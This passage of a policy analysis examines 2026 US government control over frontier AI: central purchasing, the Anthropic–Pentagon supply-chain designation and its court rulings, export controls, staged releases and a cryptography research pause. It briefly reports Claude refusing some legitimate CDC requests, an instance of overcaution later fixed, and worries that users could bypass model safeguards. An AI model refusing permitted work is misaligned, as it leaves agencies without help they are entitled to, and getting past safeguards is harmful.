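Supporters of central buying have a strong case on speed. OneGov made AI products available to millions of people in about nine months. Patrick Newbold, the technology chief at the federal agency that runs Medicare, called it a "no-brainer" to use OneGov because one buyer can negotiate for everyone, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. A nonprofit giving away a program would struggle to match that speed, since it couldn't negotiate government security approval and purchasing terms for every agency at once.

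But central buying can leave an agency with less control over its supplier. A former acting AI chief at the Transportation Department told FedScoop that agencies need to enforce their contracts themselves, and that having GSA as an intermediary could make it unclear who is accountable. This could matter in an emergency, when a health agency might need a fault fixed within hours.

Agencies can also lose the skill to choose and test tools themselves. GSA runs a shared platform, USAi, and handles purchasing and testing for the agencies that use it, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). USAi used to be free, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. It is probably good value for a small agency with no AI specialists. A large public health agency has more to lose if its own specialists leave, because GSA's staff can't be expected to know whether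 a model has misread an unusual disease pattern.

A sensible compromise is to buy the tool centrally but keep a small team in the agency to test competing models on the agency's own problems. The team could also keep an open-weight model running as a backup, in case a price rise or political dispute cuts off the main one during an outbreak.

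## Who decides on access, the company or the state

A federal agency that relied on Claude could have needed a backup twice in 2026. In February, an argument over how the Pentagon could use Claude led President Trump to tell agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer in response to a Commerce Department order about who else could use Claude.

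The case for state control rests mainly on accountability. Voters can remove a government, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Governments also have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which companies lack when they vet applicants. Supporters apply the same reasoning to tools the state buys for itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

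The case against state control is that one administration can buy a company's tools, regulate the company and decide who else gets access. Officials who don't get the contract terms they want can then punish the company in ways an ordinary customer couldn't. They can also cut off users who had no part in the dispute, such as a foreign hospital or a security researcher.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

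US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov. Their terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

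In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

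Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

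Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review.

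Few people dispute that the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Harris and Cho point out in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, and that by May it had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also blacklist Anthropic.

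### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
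| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | The government acted over a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

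Most of the difference comes from the wording. Section 3252 and FASCSA both list sabotage and malicious tampering, then end with a broader verb. Lin found that a company openly enforcing its contract in good faith isn't an adversary attempting subversion. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reasonable reading of section 3252, but held that "manipulate" in FASCSA doesn't imply hostility, so that law turns on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

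The courts disagreed about the government's motives, which the wording can't explain. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the blacklisting. According to Mondaq, she pointed out that the official who wrote the only memo analysing the risk emailed Amodei a day after the designation was final to say they were "very close here" on a contract. The D.C. Circuit thought the real reason was Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its AI safety advocacy.

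Lin's account is more convincing on the fear of sabotage, since a department that expected a supplier to sabotage its software would be unlikely to try to sign a contract with it the next day. But the appeal judges didn't need to find that fear genuine, because under their interpretation an honest supplier can still be a risk if its product won't do something the military considers necessary.

The judges also gave the Pentagon a lot of room to choose its remedy. FASCSA requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the judges accepted that ending all use of Claude was better than checking each use separately. In April the court had already refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

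On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover any government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive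 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude through OneGov, but the Pentagon's ban remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the ban as an active requirement, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### What the appeal ruling means for a supplier with safety limits

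The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the judges also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates and on past refusals, including ones the company had since fixed. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation.

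The ruling is a serious problem for anyone selling a biology model to the government, since officials could treat the model's refusals and safeguard updates as grounds to exclude the supplier. The National Law Review warns that the ruling could cover even an ordinary software company, because such a company can cut off customers who don't pay. Trusted access also depends on the supplier being able to cut customers off.

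The government has a legitimate worry about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution. But a refusal during an outbreak could delay a health agency's urgent work.

A supplier can reduce this risk without removing every safeguard. It could offer a government version, list what the model won't do, and let the agency test the model on real tasks before buying. The contract could also name someone at the company who can approve an exception within hours. These steps would not have saved Anthropic's Pentagon contract, because both sides understood the restrictions but disagreed about whether they should exist.

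In biodefence, companies and the state are most likely to clash over gain-of-function research. OpenAI has made a clash less likely by using the US government's definition of this research in its ban.

The ruling allows officials to exclude a supplier but doesn't require them to, and it covers products used in federal contracts, not sales to the public. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. Even if the government rarely does so, a company that depends on federal sales has a strong reason to give in before anyone makes a formal threat. Employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have seen this danger, since some of them, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

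### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had raised concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

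US export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this is why the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers also protested because the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Wingrove and Metz (2026) note in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 organisations had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's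 invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

The researchers had a good argument, particularly about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had planned to give only to selected institutions. The order took a tool away from known defenders to keep it from attackers who had not been identified. The order was easier to justify for Fable 5, which was on general sale, because an attacker who got past its filters would have much the same capability as a vetted Mythos user.

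The government adopted roughly this distinction two weeks later, on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies while Fable 5 stayed offline. If officials had exempted these organisations from the start, they could have avoided much of the harm to defenders.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

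- find and deal with security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The company also promised to let federal testers examine new models before release and to develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is.

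These terms gave the government a lasting role in Anthropic's releases in return for ending an 18-day ban. They may be sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether the ban fixed the original problem. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made.

The ban also alarmed some European lawmakers, who called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A foreign laboratory that joins Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program would face the same risk of being cut off by Washington, however carefully it followed the company's rules.

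### Early government access and GPT-5.6

In June Trump also signed an executive order on the most advanced models. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to offer the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Officials had until August to create standard tests of security risk.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how much the government could influence access without a binding rule. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released the model only to partners the government had approved, and planned a wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

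OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But its main rival's best models were offline under a government order at the time, so it had a good idea of what might happen if it refused.

Government approval partly addresses the complaint that private companies alone decide who gets dangerous tools, because an elected administration had a say in who received GPT-5.6. But an organisation left off the list was no better off than one that fails OpenAI's own vetting, unless it could find out why and appeal. A public authority improves on a private company mainly when it publishes its rules and accepts appeals.

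### The request to pause cryptography research

The administration went further over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret online, by asking companies to pause some of their research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. It is unclear whether all of them paused this work.

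The request became public in early December. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the findings didn't affect the official post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

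The companies had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. The news agency AFP took this as a sign that their tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

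According to VandeHei, some officials worried that China could steal the work. The fear was reasonable, because secrecy inside a company protects a discovery only if the company's security holds. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A stolen method could therefore expose those messages even after everyone had upgraded.

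But the NSA's warning drew on what the companies had found. If they had stopped before finding anything, organisations would have had less reason to hurry. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, brought its upgrade deadline forward from 2029 to 2027 because of the new information.

A pause makes more sense now than it would have then, because defenders know they need to upgrade and have new methods to adopt. Another attack on the old methods would add little to the warning and give thieves more to steal. But people still need research on the new methods to know whether they are safe before moving everything to them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, days before the joint statement, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. A general pause would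 stop such work unless it were narrowed to exempt it.

In a milder precedent from biology, a White House official advised the Paraphrase Project team not to distribute its paper, but the research continued.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the handling of the encryption problem was smart. The NSA probably has the best experts for the job. But Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because there was a formal decision. When a company quietly agrees to a private request, judges and the public have nothing to review.

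Anthropic has proposed a more open process in a draft federal bill. The Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The blogger thezvi attacks the bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, partly because it would override some state laws. Anthropic also has an interest in how Congress regulates it. Still, a court would make officials give evidence and let the company answer it. A judge could allow a short emergency ban first, so that a dangerous model wouldn't stay online during the case.

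### Whether open release escapes this control

Open release protects existing users from most of what happened in June. The export controls took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, it couldn't have switched off the copies people already had, and a public laboratory in Uganda could have kept using its copy whatever the US government decided.

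A government can still act before publication by asking a developer to delay a release or stop the research behind it. It can also refuse to buy a model or order companies in its jurisdiction to stop hosting it. Publishing a model's weights wouldn't necessarily protect its developer from a supply chain designation, because the D.C. Circuit counted training as a form of manipulation. However, an agency with its own copy could retrain the model to remove refusals it disliked.

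Open release also removes the developer's control over how the state uses a tool. The Pentagon could download gpt-oss-safeguard and change it without asking OpenAI, because the licence allows it. A developer could write a licence that bars surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it would be unlikely to discover a violation on a classified network. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov either, but it had a contract and could refuse to sign the next one.

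The losses from open release are much greater for a biology model, because the developer couldn't recall the copies, monitor their use or enforce conditions. A government that later discovered a danger would have no better options. Open release therefore limits abuse of power by companies and officials by removing their control over the model, which also leaves them unable to correct a mistake.

There is little reason to recall an auditing program such as Petri, so it avoids most of this trade-off. But anyone using Fable 5 as Petri's auditor or judge would have had to replace it in June, and their new scores might not have been comparable with the old ones. Petri's users could guard against this by also checking their results with an open-weight judge.

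An independent body would also be subject to some state control, because it would have to obey export law. To serve laboratories around the world, it would need advance permission to keep supplying them in an emergency.
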